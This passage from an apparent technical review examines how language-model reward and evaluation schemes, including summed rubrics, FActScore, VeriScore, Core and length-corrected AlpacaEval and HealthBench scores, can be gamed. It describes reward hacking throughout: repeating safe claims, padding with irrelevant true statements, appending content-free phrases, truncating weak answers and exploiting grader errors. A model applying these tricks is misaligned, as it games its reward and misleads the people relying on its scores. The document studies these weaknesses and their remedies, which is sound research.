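Training on the weighted sum had very different effects in other subjects. The researchers graded answers to 200 prompts in each subject on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and includes only useful material. Measured this way, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper has no settled explanation for the gain in writing.

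Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't fake by mentioning a term. In 195 of 300 tests, naming an item left the science reward unchanged. Adding correct material that no criterion asked for still raised the reward by 10.8 points, compared with 22.7 in medicine. A science model trained on the summed score therefore learns to write more, though the extra material needs some substance.

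Regrouping the original science criteria, scoring them as a whole, or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites them, recovered 7.5 points. In science, then, both the wording of the criteria and the way they combine seem to matter. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, compared with 27 to 32 positively weighted criteria in the other subjects. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the number and weights of its criteria.

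It is unclear whether training made the science answers worse, because the two graders disagreed in blind comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained one in 15, and had no stable preference in the rest. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the graders weighed those qualities differently. In medicine, both graders preferred the untrained model.

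### Missing criteria or the sum

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the rubric is missing criteria, a developer should be able to add them and still sum the scores. If summing is the problem, combining the scores for the existing criteria differently should help.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested both remedies on the same model. Adding one criterion, which asked the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the sum from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording raised it to 34.9, so the two remedies were about equally effective in this experiment. They also worked well together. ProRubric with the added criterion reached 43.1, a gain of 17.1 over the sum, compared with 10.8 for ProRubric alone and 8.2 for the criterion alone. The model was still 11 points below where it started.

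The result for the added criterion probably makes the first explanation look stronger than it is. The criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness, and the researchers leave it out of their method for that reason. They also gave it as much weight as an average ProRubric group. In a rubric with four groups, that is a fifth of the new total, far more than an ordinary criterion gets. The training grader also applied it crudely. It failed 54.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, rising to 81.7 per cent when the researchers added terms from the rubric but only to 57.1 per cent when they deleted the answer's key sentence. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extra material.

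Adding criteria helped far less in a second test. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same untrained model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues, and had GPT-5.4 compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's without using a rubric. After ordinary training on the summed rubric score, the trained model won 3.1 per cent of comparisons. Adding a criterion against unnecessary content and another against factual errors raised this to 4.3 per cent, and giving more weight to the absence-based criteria raised it to 8.5 per cent.

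A yes/no criterion against padding may be too blunt. If an answer has ten unnecessary sentences and the model removes one, the answer still fails the criterion, so the model gets no reward for the improvement. Ryu and colleagues instead measured the share of an answer's sentences that were both necessary and correct, which they call precision, and combined it with the rubric score. The model trained with that reward won 68.0 per cent of comparisons and wrote 3,533 characters on average, compared with 9,195 under the sum.

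This success may not count against the sum, even though they combined the two measures with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. They also tried a plain average, which is additive, and precision was 55.3 per cent, compared with 53.2 per cent under the harmonic mean and 25.5 per cent under the ordinary reward. Coverage of the rubric was lower, at 26.2 per cent against 32.5. They don't report how often the model trained on the plain average won, but for keeping out unnecessary and false sentences, including both measures in the reward appears to matter more than how they are combined.

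ProRubric's remaining weakness supports the same conclusion. In 35 medical cases where the researchers added useful but unrequested material to an answer, the reward rose by 41.4 points under the sum and by 48.8 under ProRubric. Grouping stops a model from earning credit for just naming things, but the model still has an incentive to keep adding substance. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

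The evidence against summing the verdicts has a further problem, because the experiments changed the grader's task along with the arithmetic. The formula for grouping multiplies separate verdicts, but in the experiments the grader gave a single verdict on each group, and graders often reach different verdicts when they judge requirements together. The version with one overall score gave the grader even more freedom, because a grader rating a whole answer from 1 to 10 can mark it down for rambling even if the checklist never mentions rambling. That version's good result could therefore come from dropping the sum or from the grader supplying the missing criterion.

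The experiments also do not rule out the training grader as a cause. The researchers changed the grader that evaluated the finished models, but Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every run that used a rubric grader. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria. After training on the sum, this rose to between 44 and 46 per cent. The researchers suggest that the answers often contained the key decision but buried it, and that the more lenient grader overlooked this. The model may also have learned to exploit the Doubao graders' mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini.

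A cleaner test of summing would have the grader judge each criterion separately and a program either add the verdicts or multiply them within groups. The grader's task would then be the same under both rewards, and only the arithmetic would differ.

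## Whether repeated claims earn credit, and how to stop it

Claim-checking graders need no rubric criteria or weights, so they avoid the duplicate criteria that let one fact count three times in the incident-report example. But they may reward repetition in another way, by counting a claim every time it appears in the response.

### How claim-checking produces a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, set out the procedure that most later methods follow. A language model first breaks each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A program then looks up passages in a trusted source and has a model decide whether they support each fact. For the biographies that Min and colleagues tested, the source was Wikipedia. Finally, the program calculates claim precision. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in response $y$ and $C$ is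 the source, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is its average over the prompts it answers, and in 2023 ChatGPT's was 58 per cent.

The formula gives every fact in a list the same weight, and the list can contain the same fact twice. Min and colleagues (2023) assume that the facts in the source don't overlap, but they don't assume this about the response. Their released software splits a repeated sentence into facts only once, but it adds those facts to the list each time the sentence appears.

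Grading on precision alone also rewards short answers. A biography that states only one fact, and states it correctly, scores 100 per cent. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. They also found that facts late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, so stopping early raises the score too.

The released software therefore reduces the score of a response with fewer than ten facts, or about two sentences, unless the user turns this penalty off. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) prints the penalty as $\exp((1-\gamma)/|A|)$ for responses with up to $\gamma$ facts, where $\gamma$ is normally 10. Read literally, that would cut the score of a response with ten facts to 41 per cent of its value and leave a response with eleven untouched. The intended formula is probably

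$$p = \exp\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{|A|}\right)$$

which equals 1 at ten facts and falls smoothly below that.

Another remedy, F1 at K, combines precision with a measure of how much the response says. Let $T$ be the number of claims in the response and $S$ the number that the source supports. As *FactCorrector* (2026) defines them, precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

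and F1 at K is their harmonic mean, $2PR_K/(P+R_K)$. Recall rises with each supported claim until there are $K$ of them. Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing. While $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$.

### What a restatement is worth

Suppose an incident report makes four claims: the checkout was down for 29 minutes, the database log records failed writes, the disk was full, and a software update had filled it. The logs support the first three but contain no record of an update. A second report makes the same claims and then restates four times that the disk was full. The table shows both reports' scores with $K = 8$, and the last column shows precision after the penalty for few facts, using the corrected formula.

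| Report | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 8 | F1 at 8 | Precision with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim once | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One claim restated four times | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.68 |
| The same, duplicates removed | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Repetition raises precision by 0.125 and F1 by three times as much. Most of the gain in F1 comes from recall, which is supposed to measure how much the report covers but counts statements instead. The penalty for few facts also counts statements. Recall and the penalty were meant to stop models from saying too little, but they also increase the reward for repetition.

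A short report loses F1 even when it makes no mistakes. At $K = 8$, a report with four claims, all supported, has an F1 of 0.67, and stating each claim twice raises it to 1.00. If $K$ comes from a group of wordy reports, a concise report can't get full marks without adding or repeating claims.

Repeating a claim could never lower the score under the section-by-section rubric, but it can under claim precision. If the disk had actually had plenty of space, the first report would score 2 of 4 and the second 2 of 8.

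A model can therefore raise its expected score by repeating the claims most likely to be supported. Suppose a response contains $t$ claims, of which $s$ are supported, plus one more claim that has probability $q$ of being supported. Stating that claim once gives an expected precision of $(s+q)/(t+1)$, and stating it twice gives $(s+2q)/(t+2)$. The second value is larger exactly when $q > s/t$, which means the claim is more likely to be supported than the others are on average. The best claims to repeat are the safest ones, which are often the least useful to a reader.

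### Core: keeping one informative copy

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how easily a model can raise its score by repeating claims. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by stating ten times that he is a human. In one prompt, they ask for "something tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about a footballer, repeated in paraphrased sentences.

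Jiang and colleagues also trained models to write this way without being asked. They wrote two bad biographies for each of five people, one containing only obvious facts and the other repeating easy facts and listing alternatives wherever the truth was uncertain. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced more examples in each style, which they used to train copies of Mistral and the much older GPT-2. When asked for an ordinary biography, the Mistral model trained on obvious facts scored 83 per cent and the one trained on repetition scored 78 per cent. The untrained model, which tried to give informative details, scored 54 per cent.

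Core is a filter that runs after a metric has split the response into claims and before it checks them. It gives claim $i$ a weight $w_i$ and sets $x_i$ to 1 if it keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't. It then chooses the set that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ whenever one of claims } i, j \text{ entails the other}$$

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Core checks for this with a small language model trained to recognise entailment. Two paraphrases entail each other, so Core keeps at most one of them. Core also requires a set share of the chosen claims to follow from their source sentences, because the splitting step sometimes produces unsupported claims.

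The weights measure how informative each claim is. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues start with statements that are true of almost anybody, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". A second model estimates the probability of a claim given each statement, and the weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. A claim that is certain has a weight of 0, while one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a weight of about 4.6. In the experiments, Core also discards claims that follow directly from the obvious statements.

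Weights affect which claim Core keeps when claims differ in detail. A biography might yield the claims that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Each entails the one before it, so Core can keep only one. It might keep "was a pilot" if all the weights are equal, but informativeness weights lead it to select the last claim, which is the hardest to get right.

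The table gives claim precision for Mistral's texts with and without Core, with FActScore as the underlying metric except on the medical questions.

| Subject | Ordinary text | Obvious facts | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, without Core | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Biographies, with Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| Culture, without Core | 81.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| Culture, with Core | 79.7 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
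| Geography, without Core | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| Geography, with Core | 78.3 | 53.7 | 32.7 |
| Medicine, without Core | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Medicine, with Core | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

With Core, the ordinary text again scored highest in every subject. Core also worked on texts that were only partly bad. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, gave each supported claim a 50% chance of being made false, and added obvious or repetitive sentences at the end. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

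Removing duplicates alone can't explain drops this large. A text that states one true fact five times has a precision of 1.00 before and after the duplicates are removed. The scores fell so far because Core also discards obvious claims, and because the false alternatives make up more of what is left once the repeats are gone. Jiang and colleagues ran both filters together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

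Core also took about 12 points off ordinary medical answers, far more than off ordinary text in the other subjects. Those answers may have contained a lot of padding, or the filter may have removed correct advice because it looked predictable. "Seek emergency care for chest pain" is obvious, but a patient may still need to read it. Before using a filter like this on an incident report, where the reader already knows that the service failed, someone would have to decide which statements count as obvious.

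### Relevant and irrelevant claims in VeriScore

Core's texts were designed to defeat the metric. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues looked for the same weaknesses in ordinary model outputs. They tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more accurate. They applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the long answers with VeriScore, a claim-checking metric from 2024.

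VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify and checks each against ten web search results. An earlier metric, SAFE, also discarded claims that were irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's developers dropped that step because it removed too many verifiable claims.

As a result, VeriScore gives credit for true statements that don't answer the question. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model wrote that garden designers consider the climate and the soil type, and VeriScore counted each statement as a supported claim. It also counts repeated claims. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it gave credit twice for the claim that she was a community leader, once with "a" before the phrase and once with "an". Even comparing the spelling of the two claims could have caught the repeat. Amatya and colleagues give examples of repetition but don't measure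 how often it occurs.

When a language model removed irrelevant claims, precision on biographies fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for every model that wrote at length, including the untrained one. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general questions that call for facts, precision fell by 11 to 15 points. Each of these models wrote 490 biographies, of which between 178 and 223 contained at least one true but irrelevant claim.

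These falls overstate the problem, as Amatya and colleagues acknowledge. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the filter was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed. The sample contained equal numbers from each category, so those rates may not hold for all claims. Still, with a filter this aggressive, a thorough answer would lose credit it deserved.

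Varying $K$ within the range of medians from different groups of models also changed F1 by more than 0.1 for identical responses, far more than any training method improved it.

### A training reward built on the same count

One of the five methods, FactGRPO, trains a model with a reward based on VeriScore's claims. Leaving out an optional bonus for detail, which the released settings turn off, the reward is

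$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + r_{\text{rel}}$$

where $r_{\text{rel}}$ is 0.1 if a grader prefers the response to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a response has no claims, but it also rewards length. Three supported claims out of four earn 0.60 from the first term, and six out of eight earn 0.67, although the precision is the same. The report that restated the full disk four times would earn 0.78.

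The relevance term is too small to prevent abuse. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model said that it might have no information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer earned 0.84 from the first term and nothing for relevance. On average, the trained model's biographies earned higher rewards when they contained more irrelevant claims.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward can be exploited this way, but their results don't show that training taught the model to do it. The trained model's biographies contained about 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims on average, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.4 for the trained model and 4.0 for the untrained one. The run lasted only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and the average reward barely rose. With longer training, the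 model might have learned to exploit the reward.

Another of their experiments measured repetition directly, though only in a limited way. FactAlign trains a model to produce answers with a high F1 at 100, calculated from SAFE's claims, and also scores individual sentences. When Amatya and colleagues used it to train gemma-2b, a very small model, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The answers also became shorter, and F1 fell slightly. The run gives no sign that the model learned to repeat itself for credit, but it shows that small models can repeat themselves often enough to distort a count of claims.

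A reward that counts good claims without deducting for bad ones has a similar problem. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) presents a method that prefers answers whose claims also appear in the model's other attempts at the question, and penalises claims that don't. Without the penalty, the method behaved much like one that always preferred the longest answer. Always preferring the shortest answer produced a model that made very few claims and had poor precision.

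### Credit for phrases with no content

Some automatic metrics give credit for text that makes no factual claim. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score how well a source supports a summary. To find phrases that might raise scores, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries. They then tried the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

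On four of the six metrics, these phrases alone scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, chosen because it was striking, the score of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

All four of these metrics use small models trained for this kind of task. GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted to rate the summary's consistency with the source, was barely affected. However, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2 per cent of cases when its knowledge agreed with the source, and in 3.1 per cent when the two conflicted.

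The empty phrase makes the metric more favourable to the whole summary. This differs from the fault in FActScore and VeriScore, which add a supported claim to a count. Removing duplicates would not help, because the phrase has this effect even if it appears only once. Splitting the text into claims first should help, because an empty phrase contains no claim to extract. But extraction is imperfect. VeriScore treated bare song titles as supported claims, and Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed that 24 of their 300 sampled claims were not claims.

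### What removing duplicates can get wrong

A program that removes duplicates has to recognise the same claim in different words. If it compares only the wording, it will treat "The disk was full" and "No free space remained on the volume" as separate claims. If it accepts looser matches, it may merge "The database server's disk was full" with "The backup server's disk was full" and delete a fact the engineer needs.

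Jiang and colleagues tried Core with three entailment models, and the scores for individual biographies correlated at 0.98 or higher. This suggests that the choice of model matters little for ordinary biographies, but these had few paraphrases to detect. The three models could also make the same mistakes, particularly on text full of server names or drug doses.

Entailment is harder to handle, because a detailed claim can be false while a vaguer one is true. Suppose a report says that the disk was full and, elsewhere, that it was full at 13:01, but it actually filled up an hour later. The second claim entails the first. Precision is 0.50 if the program keeps both claims, 0 if it keeps only the detailed one, and 1.00 if it keeps only the vague one. Core would normally keep the detailed claim, which discourages guessing but gives no credit for the correct diagnosis.

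Extracting the claims adds noise before any are compared. When Amatya and colleagues ran the extraction step twice on the same responses, fewer than half gave identical lists of claims. Comparing the claims also takes more work as responses grow, since eight claims form 28 pairs and 200 form 19,900. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that long responses usually contain hundreds of atomic facts, and that SAFE already puts each one through several steps.

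Removing duplicates also means that a repeated error counts only once. If a report makes three true claims and repeats one false claim in three sections, its precision is 0.50 with the duplicates and 0.75 without them. The higher score is fair if it is meant to measure how much of the report's content is correct, but less satisfactory if each repetition makes an engineer more likely to restart the wrong server.

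Developers can avoid most of these problems by scoring responses against a fixed list instead of counting the claims in them. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives each question a list of checks. A response gets full credit for meeting a check, partial credit for coming close, no credit for missing it and a negative mark for contradicting it. Each check gets one verdict, so restating a fact earns no extra credit. A response also loses less by omitting a fact than by getting it wrong. Like other rubrics, though, the list can contain duplicates, and a useful fact that isn't on the list earns nothing.

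A harsher approach is to penalise repetition directly. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to transcribe scanned pages, with a reward that gives less credit for content when the output repeats itself. A transcript has no reason to repeat anything that the page doesn't, but a report that opens with a summary has to repeat some of its claims in the body.

### Claims under several headings

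Answers A and B, the two reports on the full disk, show how these metrics would treat sectioned responses. Each contains three facts that a program could check: the times of the outage, the failed writes and the full disk. The advice to delete old logs contains nothing to verify. Answer B mentions the full disk in three sections, so it has five claims in total. The table uses $K = 5$.

| Diagnosis | Measure | Answer A | Answer B | B, duplicates removed |
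|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk was full | Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disk was full | F1 at 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Disk had space | Precision | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Disk had space | F1 at 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Removing duplicates gives the two reports equal scores whether or not the diagnosis is right. Because the concise report scores no higher, training a model on the score would neither encourage nor discourage repetition.

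It also doesn't account for the value of restatement to people who read only one section. A developer who wants to reward such restatement can add a separate criterion for sections that must make sense alone. Restatement then earns credit only when a reader needs it, and a fourth or fifth copy earns nothing.

The arithmetic applies to any text from which a program extracts claims, but the experiments used biographies, summaries and answers to general questions. None tested reports with required headings, so it is unknown how often such reports repeat a claim across sections, how much the repeats change their scores, or how reliably an entailment model would detect them.

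An extractor that discards headings may lose claims that depend on them. In Answer A, "The database server's disk was full" is a diagnosis only because it appears under the heading "Cause". Without the heading, the extractor would record that the disk was full but not that this caused the outage. It would find the causal claim in Answer B, which uses the word "because", so B would seem to contain more information than A. Attaching the heading to each sentence before extraction would prevent this, but the same fact under two headings might then no longer look like a duplicate.

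If a program keeps the first copy of each claim and then scores every section separately, Answer B's Cause section will be empty, because the Summary has already mentioned the disk. Amatya and colleagues give a precision of zero to responses with no claims. Excluding those responses instead raised precision on Alpaca-Fact from 0.101 to 0.781 for one model that mostly answered in a word or two. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates across the whole report and calculating a single score from the remaining claims.

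## Whether subtracting points for length gives a truer score

Correcting a score for length is much simpler than removing duplicate claims, because it needs only a character count, while removing duplicates requires a program that can recognise them. Some developers use a regression to estimate what the result would have been if the answers had been equally long. Others subtract a set amount for each character above a reference length. Both methods assume that long answers don't deserve the advantage being removed. If they deserve part of it, the correction makes their scores too low.

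### Predicting the result at equal length

AlpacaEval scores a model by its win rate against a baseline model. Its creators didn't control for length at first, because people in their data had shown a similar preference for longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise a model's rank by having it write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

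They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the grader prefers the model's answer is

$$\sigma\left((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths. The number $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms allow that difficulty to affect the two models differently. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ measures how much length matters. The tanh function levels off, so each additional paragraph has less effect than the one before. If $\phi$ is 1 and the other terms are 0, an answer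 has a 68 per cent chance of winning when it is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and a 72 per cent chance when it is two standard deviations longer.

To calculate the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms, and average the predictions over all the instructions. In the example, the prediction falls to 50 per cent whatever the lengths. The corrected rate still behaves like a win rate, because a model compared with itself gets exactly 50 per cent, and swapping the two models changes 60 per cent to 40 per cent.

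They tested the correction by asking models for concise answers or for as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: ordinary | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
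| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 could outscore Mixtral's ordinary answers just by adding detail. Across all six models, the correction cut the typical spread in scores between the three prompts from about 25 per cent of a model's average score to 10 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored lower than its ordinary ones after the correction, perhaps because they left out something useful.

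The correction also brought the rankings closer to human votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may like long answers too, so the improvement suggests that the grader gave length more weight than voters did, not that length should count for nothing.

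Models with short answers gained the most. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while an open model with answers of 2,521 characters fell eight. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the grader's bias toward long answers. If so, the corrected scores agree better with voters partly because the correction undoes that exploitation, and it might help less on a benchmark that nobody has tried to exploit.

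A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its strong ones at full length. The regression then attributes the failures to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at normal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent and the corrected rate was 25.9 per cent. They added a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average difference in length was harder to exploit and agreed with the Arena nearly as well (0.96), but the result is no longer a win rate.

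A deeper problem with $\phi$ is that an answer may be longer because it contains more useful content, and the regression then attributes the value of that content to length. Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca, which matches answers by length instead, has the same weakness.

### A fixed charge per character

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses a simpler correction. It contains 525 tasks taken from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, and graders score the answers against rubrics written by physicians. If $s$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $L$ is the length of the answer in characters, the length-adjusted score is

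$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(L-2000), \qquad c = 0.0000294$$

The length penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters on OpenAI's usual 0-to-100 scale. Zhao and colleagues report that Hicks and colleagues estimated this rate in the paper that introduced the benchmark, by relating score to length across verbosity conditions. The penalty therefore reflects how much scores rise when models write more.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists separate rates for the four versions of HealthBench. The last two columns below show how each rate affects a long answer and a short one.

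| Version | Charge per 500 characters | 4,400-character answer | 1,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −7.1 | +2.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | −14.4 | +6.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −18.8 | +7.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Answers under 2,000 characters gain points, and an answer of exactly 2,000 characters keeps its raw score. OpenAI accepts that a longer answer may be better if it contains more valuable information. It subtracts points for length because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, needless length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians, and developers could use length to raise scores without improving the model. The models' prompts don't mention the adjustment.

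Credit for short answers makes it possible to game the score, as in AlpacaEval. Unless OpenAI limits the credit, a blank answer gains 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. A 4,400-character answer on HealthBench Hard would need a raw score above 34.5 to beat a blank answer, and most of OpenAI's recent models average less than that, with shorter answers. Nobody is likely to submit blank answers, but a model would raise its adjusted score by giving one-line replies to questions it expected to fail.

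### Raw and adjusted scores of current models

OpenAI reports both scores and average response lengths for its own models. The table combines figures from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on 22 September.

| Model | Professional: raw | Length | Adjusted | HealthBench: raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
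| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

On HealthBench Professional, adjusting for length lowers every score but doesn't change the order of the nine models in the two cards. On the original HealthBench, it changes the order substantially. GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the nine and the lowest adjusted score, while GPT-6 Astra moves from sixth place to first. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 2.8 points below GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and 0.5 points above it afterwards.

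The raw scores on HealthBench Professional are a rough check on which HealthBench ranking to believe. Across the nine models, their rank correlation with HealthBench scores is −0.68 when the HealthBench scores are raw and 0.58 when they are adjusted. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional more informative because improvements on it have been much better at predicting improvements on the company's other internal tests. If OpenAI is right, the adjustment makes HealthBench more trustworthy. But nine models from one developer are a small sample, and OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. The adjusted HealthBench scores of all the models except GPT-5.1 lie between 54.0 and 58.3.

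### Estimating the slope on a clinical benchmark

Zhao and colleagues published more detail about their own adjustment. They took a third of the open-ended cases in their Chinese clinical benchmark, 284 with an explicit question and 122 based on laboratory reports. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered each case three times, once when asked for a concise but complete interpretation, once for simply an interpretation, and once for a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters with the concise prompt to 1,905 with the detailed one, and Qwen's grew from 824 to 2,519.

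For each model and type of case, they drew the best straight line through the three average scores.

| Type of case | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 0.079 | 0.042 |
| Laboratory report | 0.052 | 0.057 |

The score gains per 1,000 characters average 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. On cases with an explicit question, the measured effect of length was almost twice as large for DeepSeek as for Qwen. Each line has only three averages, which is too few to tell whether the relationship between length and score is linear.

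Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the scores of all ten models in their study for length, using the average rate. The reference length was the median length of the models' ordinary answers, 1,151 characters for explicit questions and 1,730 for laboratory reports. An answer with a safety-critical error scored zero however short it was. The adjustment did not change the models' ranking for laboratory reports (a rank correlation of 1.00). For explicit questions the correlation was 0.93, and the most visible change was in second place, where Kimi-K3 (0.442 before, 0.456 after) replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (0.453 before, 0.407 after).

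High rank correlations mean that the adjustment matters little to a reader who mainly wants to know which model is best. They don't show that the adjusted scores are more accurate, because an adjustment that changed nothing would have a correlation of 1.00, and Zhao and colleagues had no outside standard to compare the scores with.

Zhao and colleagues call the exercise a sensitivity analysis and say that it doesn't remove the influence of length. The prompts changed the content of the answers along with their length, so the slope measures the effects of both. A model asked for a detailed interpretation of a blood test may explain one more abnormal result and may rightly earn a point for it under the rubric.

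Developers also cannot apply the slope from one benchmark to another. Zhao and colleagues' models wrote in Chinese, where 1,000 characters contain far more information than in English, so it is a coincidence that the 0.058 slope is almost the same as OpenAI's rate for the original HealthBench, which comes to 0.060 per 1,000 characters.

### When short answers leave out what the reader needs

The main objection to subtracting points for length is that it rewards answers that are short because something is missing. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) provide some evidence for this in *MDIA*. MDIA is a medical system built by their company, TietAI, in which several language models divide the work of answering a question. On the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional, its answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute to missing content that the rubrics required. Answers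 of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71.

Subtracting points for length gives extra credit to the shortest answers, which did worst. The credit is small, though. Cutting an answer from 2,500 characters to 1,000 gains 0.044, while the two groups' averages differ by 0.21. A model would therefore rarely benefit from leaving out something important. The penalty matters more for minor content, because a 500-character caveat must add at least 1.47 points out of 100 to be worth including. A warning that applies to few patients might not add that much.

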